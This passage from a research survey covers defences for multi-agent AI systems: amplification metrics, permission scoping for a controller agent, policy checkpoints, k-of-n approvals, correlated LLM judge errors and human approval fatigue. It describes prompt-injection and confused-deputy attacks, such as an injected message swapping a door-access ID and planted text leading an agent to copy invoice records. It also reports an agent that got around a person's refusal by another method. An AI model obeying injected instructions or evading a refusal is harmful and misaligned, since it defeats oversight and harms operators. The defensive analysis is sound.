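Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, propose a defence that tests messages before they reach an agent. They based it on a pilot experiment that seems to show much stronger amplification than the bank tests. Six agents worked on a task together, and the researchers attacked the tool use of one of them. They represented the state of each agent, and of the whole system, as a list of numbers and calculated

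**deviation = ‖attacked state − normal state‖ / ‖normal state‖ × 100%**

where the double bars mean the length of a vector. No agent's state deviated by more than 3.00%, but the system's state deviated by 51.78%, about 17 times as much.

These two percentages aren't directly comparable because they have different denominators. Shi and colleagues don't explain how they combined the agents' states in the pilot. If they placed the six lists end to end, the system's deviation could not have exceeded 3.00%. If they added or averaged the lists, the deviation could have been much larger than 3.00%, but only if the normal states nearly cancelled each other out.

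For example, suppose one agent's state is 100 and another's is −90, so the sum is 10. If each rises by 2.7, the agents change by 2.7% and 3.0%, but the sum rises to 15.4, a change of 54%. The percentage is large because the original sum was small, not because the change spread or grew. For six agents to produce a deviation of 51.78% this way, the length of the normal sum would have to be less than 6% of the agents' combined lengths. A neural network that combines the states could also produce a large deviation in other ways. The pilot may show that the combined state is a sensitive warning signal, but it doesn't show that the attack did 17 times as much harm.

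SAIGuard represents the agents as a network and uses a neural network to estimate how a new message would affect each agent and the system as a whole. A second component, trained only on runs without attacks, then tries to reconstruct the estimated states. It reconstructs familiar patterns well, so a large error suggests the message is abnormal. SAIGuard blocks suspicious messages from outside. If someone has altered a message between two honest agents, it has the sender write it again.

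In tests with eight agents and four kinds of attack, SAIGuard lowered average attack success from 34.62% to 5.37%. The best competing defence, which isolates suspicious agents, lowered it to 16.51%. Average accuracy on the agents' tasks was 89.83% with SAIGuard and 80.13% with that competitor. SAIGuard acts on individual messages, which may preserve useful work that cutting off a whole agent would lose.

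Modelling how messages spread seems to contribute less than the pilot implies. When Shi and colleagues removed the simulation, the system's F1 score for detecting harmful messages in a memory-poisoning test, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number, fell only from 98.68% to 95.95%. Most of the harmful messages were therefore recognizable without any estimate of their later effects. The attacks also came from existing datasets and methods, not from an attacker trying to write messages that look normal to SAIGuard.

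### Counting compromised agents

Amplification can also mean the number of agents that an attack takes over. *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (Sharma, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) defines an amplification factor, α, as the average number of new agents that each compromised agent infects. It resembles the reproduction number of a disease. If α is 2, one compromised agent leads to 2 more, then 4, then 8, for a total of 15 after three steps. If α stays at 0.5, the expected total never exceeds 2.

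Their model also gives the chance that a particular agent becomes compromised. If several compromised agents send it messages, and message i gets past its defences with probability pᵢ, then

**P(compromised) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…**

If three senders each succeed 20% of the time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. This assumes the attempts are independent, which is doubtful if all three messages carry the same malicious text.

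This measure suits attacks that copy themselves from agent to agent, but it is of little use for assessing a controller with broad permissions. The compromised server agent that gets the logs wiped infects no other proposer, so α is 0 among the proposers even though the attack affects 200 servers. Sharma and colleagues also use "blast radius" to mean the number of compromised agents, but a company deciding how much authority to give its controller needs to count the affected servers.

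### Rerunning without the interaction

The clean and attacked runs of the simulated bank include the same interactions, so comparing them can't show whether interaction made the harm worse. The with-and-without comparison that Yang and colleagues propose takes four sets of runs: clean and attacked, each with and without the relation in question. The contribution of the interaction is then

**(attacked − clean, with the relation) − (attacked − clean, without it)**

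Suppose that with the controller connected, an average of 30 servers are damaged in attacked runs and 2 in clean runs, where the damage comes from honest agents' mistakes. With the controller disconnected, the averages are 10 and 1. The interaction between the attack and the controller then accounts for (30 − 2) − (10 − 1) = 19 servers. Comparing only the attacked and clean runs of the connected system would give 28, which includes damage that the compromised agent could have done alone.

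In the simulated bank, a researcher could give the decision engine the false risk rating and the other specialists only the true one. If the engine still approved the transfers, the attack would not depend on misleading the other specialists. Giving the engine the true rating and the specialists the false one would test whether misled specialists can cause a wrong approval by themselves. Wang and Mannby did something similar when they gave their aggregators the original passage as well as the misled worker's report.

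Yang and colleagues found 21 works that evaluated attacks that also have a single-agent equivalent, but only 6 compared the multi-agent results with those from a single agent.

Some failures, such as collusion and manipulation of a group vote, require several agents, so testing one agent alone would remove the failure being studied. For these failures, Yang and colleagues recommend keeping all the agents and changing the relation between them, for instance by blocking a communication link. Of 36 works that needed such a test, 12 included one. An attack can also combine separately acceptable parts into a forbidden plan, so a researcher has to test the parts both alone and together.

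## What the controller is permitted to do

Checks on agents' outputs can miss a false report, but a designer can still limit the harm by giving the controller fewer permissions when it carries out another agent's proposal.

### How one account collects everyone's permissions

A controller needs every permission that an accepted proposal might require. Suppose one server agent proposes restarts, another proposes patches and a third proposes deleting old logs. The controller must be able to do all three, on any server that any agent might name. Its permissions grow whenever the company adds an agent or a new kind of task.

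Each added permission makes the controller a more powerful confused deputy. If the restart agent proposes deleting the logs on server 150, the server checks the controller's permissions rather than the agent's.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, a guidance page from a software-security non-profit, describes a similar fault. A tool that should act for one user instead connects through a privileged account that can open every user's files. The page lists a compromised peer agent as one trigger. OWASP recommends carrying out each action in the context of the specific user and having the downstream system, rather than a language model, decide what to permit. The equivalent for a controller is to carry out each proposal in the context of the agent that wrote it.

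Unused permissions are common. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite one vendor's analysis in which accounts on several cloud platforms used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. A designer therefore can't rely on the controller's model to avoid using its extra permissions.

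### Standing credentials and single-use permits

A standing credential works for every task until somebody revokes it. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a coding assistant to summarize the open issues in one GitHub repository, which takes two read-only tools. If the user connected the assistant with an older type of access token, it has about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and it can use them in every repository the user can open. In one reported attack, text in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token that could only read the one repository would have prevented this, but the user's next task might be to fix a bug, which requires write access.

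Parkinson and colleagues propose lending agents extra permissions for a short time. An agent keeps a small set permanently and requests the rest as leases, which in their example last up to 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. Each lease uses up a budget, faster for more powerful permissions, and the agent can see how much a lease will use before requesting it. In a hypothetical bug fix, an agent reads the code for six minutes, then adds write access for another six, using 93 units in total. Requesting both for 20 minutes at the start would use 240. The numbers are illustrative, and the paper leaves open whether agents would respond to such charges.

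A time limit does little against a fast attack. With a 20-minute lease on all 200 servers, a program could wipe every log in the first minute. Parkinson and colleagues accept that their budget limits exposure rather than harm, and they recommend banning irreversible actions or requiring separate approval for them.

A narrower permit names one action, its target and its settings, and works only once. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a permission system for chains of agents that requires such permits for high-impact actions. A program computes a hash, a short code that changes whenever its input does, from the action's type, target and settings, so a permit to restart server 12 can't be used to restart server 112. But single-use permits achieve little if the controller can get one for any action, so the component that issues them needs a rule for refusing requests.

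### Intersecting three scopes

A scope is a set of permitted pairs, each made up of an action and a resource, such as (restart, server 12). The rule for issuing a permit is:

**permitted action = controller's scope ∩ proposer's scope ∩ task's scope**

An action can go ahead only if it belongs to all three sets. If the controller's scope covers 200 servers and the compromised agent's covers 10, a proposal from that agent to wipe the logs on all 200 can affect at most those 10. If the task is to repair a website that runs on four servers, only two of which are among the agent's 10, the limit is two.

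If the chances of selection and approval stay the same, the expected reach falls from 30 servers to 10 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The agent can already change its 10 servers directly, so the controller no longer gives the attacker access to any others.

The scope has to pair each action with the resources it may be used on. Suppose an agent is allowed to read the logs of all 200 servers but restart only 10. A system that keeps actions and servers in separate lists would record "read, restart" in one and all 200 servers in the other, so it would let the agent restart all 200. Muruaga's basic scope uses separate lists, although an optional setting specifies which resources go with each action.

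The rule also blocks useful work. An urgent patch for the whole fleet must reach 200 servers, but the rule limits it to 10, whichever agent proposes it. Five agents with 10 servers each cover at most 50, so no proposal could reach the other 150.

A company can avoid this by setting separate limits on what an agent may change directly and what it may propose. If each of the five agents monitors a different group of 40 servers, it could be allowed to propose restarts for all 40 but change only 10 by itself. Together the agents would cover the fleet, and a compromised agent could reach 40 servers through the controller, with an expected reach of 6. Patching every server would still need an exception, such as a task that an administrator starts and other people approve, perhaps with installation in stages.

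Identifying the proposer can also be difficult. If the controller's language model merges proposals from two agents with no servers in common, no server falls within both agents' scopes, and the system would have to refuse the merged plan. It could instead check each step against the scope of the agent that suggested it, but one agent's text may have influenced the other's suggestion. If an honest agent proposes a restart because it read a false log entry, the system checks the restart against the honest agent's scope. To apply the attacker's narrower scope, the system would have to track the source of everything the honest agent had read.

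The task's scope must also come from a source that the attacker can't alter. In Muruaga's system, whoever starts the session declares the scope in advance, and the agents can't change it. If a language model worked out the scope from a support ticket, the ticket's author could try to widen it.

### A checkpoint outside the models

A designer could write the rule into the controller's prompt, but an attacker who can get the controller's model to accept a bad proposal might also get it to ignore the rule. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a separate program that every action must go through before it takes effect. The process has four steps.

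1. **Normalize the proposal.** The program converts the proposal into a standard record with fields such as actor, operation, resource and parameters. In Fatmi's example, the sentence "Deploy the payments service to production" and two differently worded tool calls all produce the same record. The program discards the agent's reasons, so a persuasive argument can't affect the decision.
2. **Evaluate the policy.** Ordinary code compares the record with the policy and the current state of the system, then returns "permit", "defer" or "deny". The same inputs always give the same answer, and a failure or timeout never results in "permit".
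3. **Issue a permit.** The program signs a permit containing a hash of the record, the version of the policy and a summary of the system's state.
4. **Execute.** The tool runs the action only if it receives a valid permit for that exact action.

The first three steps are ineffective without the fourth. In Safin and colleagues' experiment, forged approvals stopped working once the Executor required a signed token and checked its own policy. The checkpoint would not protect the server company if an old administrator password still let the controller log in to the servers directly. Fatmi assumes that the tools accept only actions the checkpoint has approved, and a company has to make that true by removing every other route to them.

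Fatmi tested a prototype on a single Apple M1 computer. The median decision took 2.2 milliseconds, and 95% took less than 9.7. All 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly failed, as did 10,000 attempts through different software and 10,000 with an old permit. The paper also reports "coverage" of 0.9993 in normal operation, which is hard to reconcile with these results. Fatmi defines coverage as one minus the share of execution attempts that ran without a valid permit, so taken literally, seven attempts in 10,000 ran without one. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberate faults and malformed requests in the test, so the figure may include requests that the tools rejected.

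The checkpoint doesn't apply the intersection rule automatically. The actor field contains the identity on whose behalf the action runs. If the controller enters its own identity, a policy based on that identity will permit an attack to change all 200 servers, and the audit record will show every change accurately. The record also needs to include the proposer's name, filled in by a program that no agent can influence.

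### Permissions on data and on tools

CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, restricts what untrusted data can do. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says it follows the dual LLM pattern, so untrusted text isn't supposed to change the sequence of tool calls. Muruaga adds that CaMeL uses capabilities to keep private data from leaving the system. With controls like these, an agent could be allowed to read a contract and to send email, but not to email the contract to a stranger.

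Ji and colleagues found a way to misuse a permitted step. In their smart-home example, the owner asks the system to give a daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker who can add text to that message gets the system to use the attacker's ID instead. The plan doesn't change, but the wrong person gets access. They report only this one demonstration and give no success rate.

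Progent applies permissions to individual tools. Muruaga describes it as a language for writing policies about tool calls, with a program that compares each new version of a policy with the previous one. A new version that only removes permissions takes effect automatically, but somebody must approve one that adds any. For example, a server agent with permission to restart 10 servers might read a ticket about server 12 and narrow its policy to that server. If an attacker later injected an instruction to restart server 15, the agent could not widen the policy again without approval.

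According to Muruaga, Progent's developers report that 1.0% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded when Progent generated its policies automatically, and none did when people wrote them. On Agent Security Bench, another attack benchmark, 3.9% succeeded with automatic policies. Muruaga also compared an earlier version of Progent with the system in *Bounded Agents* and found that both stopped every attack on AgentDojo. During those attacks, the earlier Progent completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks, compared with 58.8% and 86.7% for Muruaga's system. The average difference was within the two-point margin that Muruaga had set in advance for treating the systems as equivalent.

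Progent guarantees that a single agent's permissions won't grow over time without approval, but it doesn't limit how much broader the controller's permissions can be than that agent's.

### Narrowing authority down a chain

Muruaga's guarantee relates the scopes of members of a delegation chain. A person gives a task to an orchestrator, which gives part of it to a sub-agent, which may delegate again. A program outside the models computes the scope each member receives, which is the intersection of its delegator's scope and the scope of its own role.

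The blast radius of the member at position i is

**BR(i) = R(i) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ ceiling(i) − used(i)}**

R(i) is the set of resources in that member's scope. The operator gives each resource r a value, blast(r), between 0 and 1. The ceiling is the total the member may use, and used(i) is how much the chain has used by that point.

Suppose the server company gives the payment server a value of 0.9 and each of the other 199 servers a value of 0.05. If the controller has a ceiling of 1 and has used 0.2, it has 0.8 left, which is too little to change the payment server. The blast radius therefore contains the other 199 servers. The controller could change any one of them next, but changing 16 would use up the remaining 0.8.

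The monotonicity theorem states that authority never widens from one member to the next:

**BR(i) ⊆ BR(i − 1)**

Intersecting scopes can only remove resources, so R(i) lies within R(i − 1). The ceiling can't rise, and each member inherits at least the amount its delegator has used, so the remaining budget can't grow. Therefore, if a delegator can't access a resource, no member further down can access it.

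In the server company, the controller is above the compromised agent in the chain, so the theorem guarantees that the agent's 10 servers are among the controller's 200. That remains true when the agent sends the controller a proposal and the controller wipes all 200 servers within its own scope. Neither blast radius has widened, so the attack doesn't contradict the theorem.

Muruaga describes the theorem's practical consequence more broadly, as a guarantee that an attacker who compromises a sub-agent can do no more damage than that sub-agent's scope and budget allow. This is true of actions the sub-agent takes itself, but not if a controller with a wider scope follows the sub-agent's advice. The system treats messages from sub-agents as data and never as authorization, so a message can't widen the controller's scope, but it can influence how the controller uses that scope. The controller's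 budget and declared task may still stop the action, but these protections are separate from the theorem. Muruaga's 99 test chains, each two to eight hops long, all gave the expected results, but none of the paper's test categories involves a delegator acting on a sub-agent's advice.

The intersection rule closes this gap by treating execution as another step in the chain, which then runs from person to controller to proposer to executor. The executor can receive no more than the proposer's scope, so by the theorem the damage is limited to 10 servers.

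### Direct and effective authority

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) includes the upward influence that the theorem leaves out. An agent's direct authority is the set of actions assigned to it. Its effective authority also includes the actions of every agent it can influence, directly or through others. One agent may influence another if it can write to something the other reads. If two agents can exchange messages, Parisel assumes influence runs both ways, because results, files and injected text can travel back along a channel meant for delegation. The analysis keeps only the links whose potential reach meets a threshold the company sets.

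In Parisel's hypothetical company, one agent can write to a feed of rates and to a queue, both in the Finance division. A second agent reads the queue and can also read a signing key in Engineering. The distance between two resources depends on the smallest organizational unit that contains both:

**distance = sensitivity / 2^(2D + 1)**

D is the unit's depth in the organization, with the whole company at 0. Sensitivity ranges from 1 to 2. An agent's radius is the greatest distance between any two resources that its actions involve. For the first agent alone, the shared unit is Finance, at depth 2. The sensitivity is 1.75, so the radius is 1.75 / 32 = 0.0546875. Once the signing key counts as part of the agent's effective authority, the shared unit is Operations, at depth 1, and the radius is 1.75 / 8 = 0.21875.

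The arithmetic is correct. The formula multiplies the distance by four for each level up the organization. Parisel notes that it measures how widely an agent's authority extends across the company, not how severe an action is. A fourfold increase in radius therefore doesn't mean four times as much harm. For example, reading a file and deleting it have a distance of zero because they involve the same resource.

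The measure could miss the server company's problem. If all 200 servers belong directly to one unit and are equally sensitive, any two of them are the same distance apart, so the compromised agent's radius would be the same whether its effective authority covered 10 servers or 200. The link to the controller could also fall below the threshold and drop out of the analysis. The distinction between direct and effective authority is still useful, but counting the servers would suit this company better than measuring the radius.

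Parkinson and colleagues point out that a system which issues credentials can measure only the authority it has issued, so its count can be too low. It may miss a password stored inside a tool, or a confused deputy that will act on an agent's behalf.

### Blocking a path of influence

Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, which checks paths of influence while the agents are working. It uses mandatory access control, which means the agents are bound by system-wide rules they can't change. The operator labels each agent as trusted or unverified and gives each tool several labels, including one for how sensitive its effects are. During a user's request, SEAgent records which agents and tools have passed information to one another.

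One SEAgent rule blocks any path from an unverified agent to a tool with more than low sensitivity, however many agents are in between. In the researchers' example, a search agent from an outside supplier has no access to the front door, so it asks a trusted smart-lock agent to open it. SEAgent finds the path from the search agent through the lock agent to the unlocking tool and blocks the action, which the lock agent would otherwise carry out. A check on the lock agent's permissions alone would have allowed the action.

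SEAgent lowered the success rate of prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo from 39.14% to zero. The researchers evaluated it against confused-deputy attacks only through a case study, because they found no large benchmark for those attacks.

SEAgent's usability results were mixed. On everyday tool-use tasks, its share of correct tool calls ranged from about 8 points below the unprotected agent's to about 4 points above it, depending on the number of tools. SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks, both because the researchers had labelled Wikipedia as an unverified source. In another version of the test, which used SEAgent's memory component, accuracy on two-tool tasks was 50.0%, compared with 74.4% for the unprotected agent. The researchers turned off the labels and rules for the multi-agent tests, so those results don't show how much legitimate cooperation the rules would block.

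The labels are a weak point when an attacker takes over a trusted agent, because the agent keeps its trusted label. SEAgent has another rule that forbids using unverified outside content to trigger sensitive changes. This rule could catch an injected ticket, but not an attacker who controls the agent's output directly. SEAgent also allows any action that matches no rule, whereas Fatmi's and Muruaga's systems refuse any action they can't confirm is permitted. The server company could label all five agents as unverified, but then the controller could not carry out any of their sensitive proposals, including necessary patches.

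### Harm within the permitted scope

The main objection to permission limits is that they can still allow harmful actions. The compromised agent can still propose wiping the logs on its own 10 servers. If one of those servers runs the payment system, restarting it at the wrong moment could do more damage than restarting 50 others. Fatmi explicitly excludes the question of whether an action is a good idea. Muruaga also excludes it, along with checks on the parameters of individual actions.

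Muruaga's results show how much harm this can leave. In the AgentDojo tests, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one to simulate an attacker who controlled the model. The other benchmark, InjecAgent, contains 1,054 attacks on agents that use tools. There, Muruaga checked only whether the rules would block the attacker's tool, so every attack counts as successful when there are no rules.

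| Benchmark | Type of attack | Success without the rules | Success with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Sending out data or money | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo | Manipulation, such as changing a scheduled payment | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent | Data theft | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | Direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |

Data theft usually takes two actions, such as reading a private document and then sending an email. Muruaga's system can permit each action but forbid the combination within one session. Direct harm may take only one permitted action with a bad target or setting, and a rule against combinations wouldn't stop it. On AgentDojo, 18 attacks succeeded despite the rules. In 14, the attacker's action was the same type as the user's task, such as adding a calendar event. The other four succeeded because the list of forbidden combinations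 didn't include reading and then deleting.

The server company could forbid turning off backups and deleting logs in the same session, even if different agents proposed the two actions. This protection depends on a complete list of forbidden pairs. Removing one pair from the InjecAgent list raised the success rate for data theft from zero to 39.9%. An attacker could also get around the rule by proposing the two actions in separate sessions, because the system doesn't carry its record of past actions from one session to the next.

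These protections also prevented some legitimate work. In separate AgentDojo tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6's task completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points with all the rules in force. The drop was 8.6 points when the test simulated a person approving actions blocked only for lack of approval.

A company can reduce the remaining harm by restricting the parameters of actions as well as the actions themselves. For example, it might allow agents to delete only logs more than 90 days old. SEAgent's rules can similarly check whether an email address belongs to a trusted organization. Someone has to write each rule, and an unusual but legitimate request may violate it.

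The company should also consider which servers an agent can affect, since a limit of 10 is little protection if the payment server is one of them. It could remove that server from every agent's scope and have an administrator restart it when needed. Restarts would be slower, but no proposal could take the server down.

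## Requiring several independent approvals

Taking the payment server out of every agent's scope also stops the agents from repairing it. The company could instead let agents propose changes to that server but require several approvals before the controller carries out a change. An attacker who controls one agent would then need other approvers to approve a harmful change by mistake.

### How many approvals to require

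Under a k-of-n rule, the controller acts only if at least k of the n approvers accept the proposal. If f of them are compromised, k must be greater than f, or the compromised approvers could pass any action by themselves. They could also block every action unless k is at most n − f, the number of honest approvers. With five approvers and one compromised, k can therefore be 2, 3 or 4. With two compromised, only k = 3 meets both conditions. (Systems in which several controllers must agree with one another face stricter limits.)

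Honest approvers also make mistakes, so these conditions are only a minimum. Suppose the compromised approver accepts every harmful action and refuses every good one. Each of the four honest approvers independently accepts a harmful action with probability 0.2 and a good one with probability 0.9. At k = 4, a harmful action needs at least three honest mistakes:

**P(harmful action passes) = 4 × 0.2³ × 0.8 + 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.027**

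A good action needs all four honest approvers, which has probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.656.

| Approvals required | Harmful action passes | Good action passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.0% | 99.6% |
| 3 | 18.1% | 94.8% |
| 4 | 2.7% | 65.6% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 0% |

If all five approvers were honest, a harmful action would pass 5.8% of the time at k = 3, so one compromised approver roughly triples the risk.

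Requiring four approvals instead of three blocks about 15 more of every 100 harmful actions, but also about 29 more of every 100 good ones. If one proposal in 100 is harmful, the stricter rule is worthwhile only if a harmful action does at least about 190 times as much damage as blocking a good one. Wiping the payment server may do that much damage, but restarting a test machine probably doesn't.

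### A veto for every approver

At k = 5, every approver has a veto, so the compromised one can stop all work. It could also block only certain actions, such as the patch that would close the attacker's way in. An attacker may not need to control an approver, since planted text led the honest Validator in Safin and colleagues' pipeline to refuse most legitimate tasks.

The company must also decide what happens when an approver doesn't answer. If silence counts as refusal, a crashed agent has a veto. If it counts as approval, an attacker can gain votes by disabling honest agents.

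A middle option is to let a veto delay an action instead of ending it. The veto would send the proposal to a person, who could overrule the veto. A compromised agent could still slow the company down, but frequent vetoes would attract attention. An absolute veto is safer when it belongs to a fixed program, such as one that blocks any deletion of the last remaining backup, because a compromised agent can't use persuasion to change the program's rule.

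### Separating proposers from approvers

A compromised agent that can vote on its own proposal already has one of the k approvals it needs. Separation of duties prevents this by barring the proposer from voting. In the example, only the four honest agents would then vote on the compromised agent's proposal, and at k = 3 it would pass 2.7% of the time instead of 18.1%. Raising k to 4 and keeping the proposer's vote gives the same figure, because the compromised agent always approves its own proposal and still needs three honest approvals.

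Requiring several approvals can also block good actions. When an honest agent proposes one, the remaining approvers are three honest agents and the compromised one. At k = 3, all three honest approvers must accept, which happens 72.9% of the time.

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder recommended a similar arrangement, which they called separation of privilege. They argued that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one, because different people or programs can hold the keys. The protection disappears if one agent can obtain both keys. The company therefore has to give each approver its own credentials, prevent the proposer from choosing who votes, and tie each approval to the exact action, as a single-use permit does.

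### When honest approvers share a mistake

The figures in the table assume that honest approvers err independently. But suppose all four read the same monitoring log, and there is a 10% chance that a false entry misleads them all. At k = 4, a harmful action now passes with probability

**0.1 + 0.9 × 0.027 ≈ 0.124**

The fifth vote (k = 5) now cuts the risk only from 12.4% to 10.1%, whereas before it cut the risk from 2.7% to 0.16%. Adding more approvers who read the same log can't bring the risk below 10%.

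This is only partly because the shared log raises each approver's error rate from 20% to 28%. If the approvers were more careful the rest of the time, so that they still erred 20% of the time overall, the harmful action would still pass 10.5% of the time at k = 4. Corrupted shared context misled honest agents in this way in Rahman and colleagues' simulated bank, and Yang and colleagues warn that a shared model can also make agreement look like stronger evidence than it is.

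### How often language models make the same mistakes

The 60% figure that Reid and colleagues cited comes from a leaderboard of 71 models, where two wrong models choosing at random would give the same answer a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a lower rate of 42% on a leaderboard of 349 models, but chance would produce only about 13% there. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

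A correlation gives a more direct measure of how much a vote is worth. It is 0 if one model's errors reveal nothing about another's, and 1 if both always err on the same items. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, a standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent votes they amount to:

**effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The average correlation between models was 0.391, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

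When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and chose to include sentences on which people disagreed, so some of these errors may be defensible. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes.

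Newer models share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges were worth about 1.4 independent ones. Majority voting raised accuracy only slightly, from an average of 92% for the individual models to 93.3%.

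The example's invented 10% risk of a false log entry implies a correlation of about 0.29 between honest approvers, which is lower than either of these measurements. The tasks differ too much to compare the numbers directly, but the example isn't especially pessimistic. The measured correlations come from ordinary mistakes, whereas an attacker who can test a proposal on one model in advance may find a version that fools the others too.

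### Whether different models, prompts or evidence help

Using models from different companies does little by itself to make their approvals independent. In Kohli's test, a panel made up of the best judge from each of the seven model families provided 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full panel of nine judges provided. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

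Mixing strong and weak models had a larger effect. The average correlation between a leading model and a smaller open-weight model was 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83 and the accuracy of a majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. However, a panel of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was more accurate, at 93.3%. On 300 pairs about safety, the mixed panel did best, at 71.3% compared with 68.0% for the panel of three. Weak models make different mistakes partly because they make more of them, so a company should measure a mixed panel's accuracy on its own decisions before relying on it.

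Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the possible answers and increased the randomness of the models' output, but the panel was still worth between 2.15 and 2.18 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered this to 1.94, and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%.

Using a different source of evidence has better support, although the effective vote count may not reflect its value. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven models judge whether computer programs were correct, then replaced one model's vote with the result of running tests. The effective vote count barely changed. But when the original vote was 4 to 3, which happened in 16.2% of cases, accuracy rose by 11.2 percentage points. In the other cases accuracy could not change, because one vote can't overturn a majority of 5 to 2 or more.

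In one case, the panel voted 4 to 3 against a correct program after one model produced its own mistaken derivation. The program passed the tests, which reversed the decision.

The tests alone were right 87.6% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the seven models and 85.6% for the best way of combining them. This comparison favours the tests, because Shu chose them from the same set that defined a correct program, so they could never reject a correct program. Even so, treating a good test as one vote among seven wastes much of its value. The server company could require every patch to pass a trial on a spare machine before any agent votes. The trial would catch a patch that crashes the machine, but not one that quietly installs a back door.

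### How reliable human approvers are

A person may notice something that every model misses, but people also often approve harmful actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people who didn't work in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40.3% of the time.

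Participants approved an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time but a public post about the user's travels only 21% of the time. Many may have considered the call helpful, so approving it was not necessarily careless. Excluding the call, the average approval rate falls to about 32%. Nothing real was at stake, and no attacker was trying to make the actions look harmless.

Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, describes an experiment on permission prompts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Each of 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

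An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't protecting their own work, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. But a second approver can add little. In the detailed counts, the testers caught six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, or about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's.

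Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so the high rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they pay more attention when deciding about a whole task. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask users to approve a plan once instead of approving each step. This works only if ordinary code enforces the plan.

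An agent may also get around a refusal. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests, and the agent continued by another method. The company should therefore record what the person refused to allow, such as deleting the logs, and block other commands that have the same effect.

### What the approver sees

Some approval prompts don't contain enough information to decide well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 cases, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits any code the script contains.

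The danger may also lie in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice records into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both acceptable, so the approver can spot the problem only by knowing what went into the file.

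The researchers compared four ways of presenting such requests. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
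| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving approvers more information. The effect of the final addition, which told them, for instance, that the attachment came from full invoice records, is less certain. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, approvers accepted 7 of 30 unsafe actions with or without it.

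These differences matter more when several people vote. If four honest people each had the 55.0% error rate and erred independently, a harmful action would pass 39% of the time in the 4-of-5 example. At a 24.2% error rate, it would pass 4.6% of the time. Real approvers would probably do worse than the study's participants, because they see far fewer harmful requests and have less reason to stay alert. They would also make the same errors if they all read the same misleading description of what the action would do.

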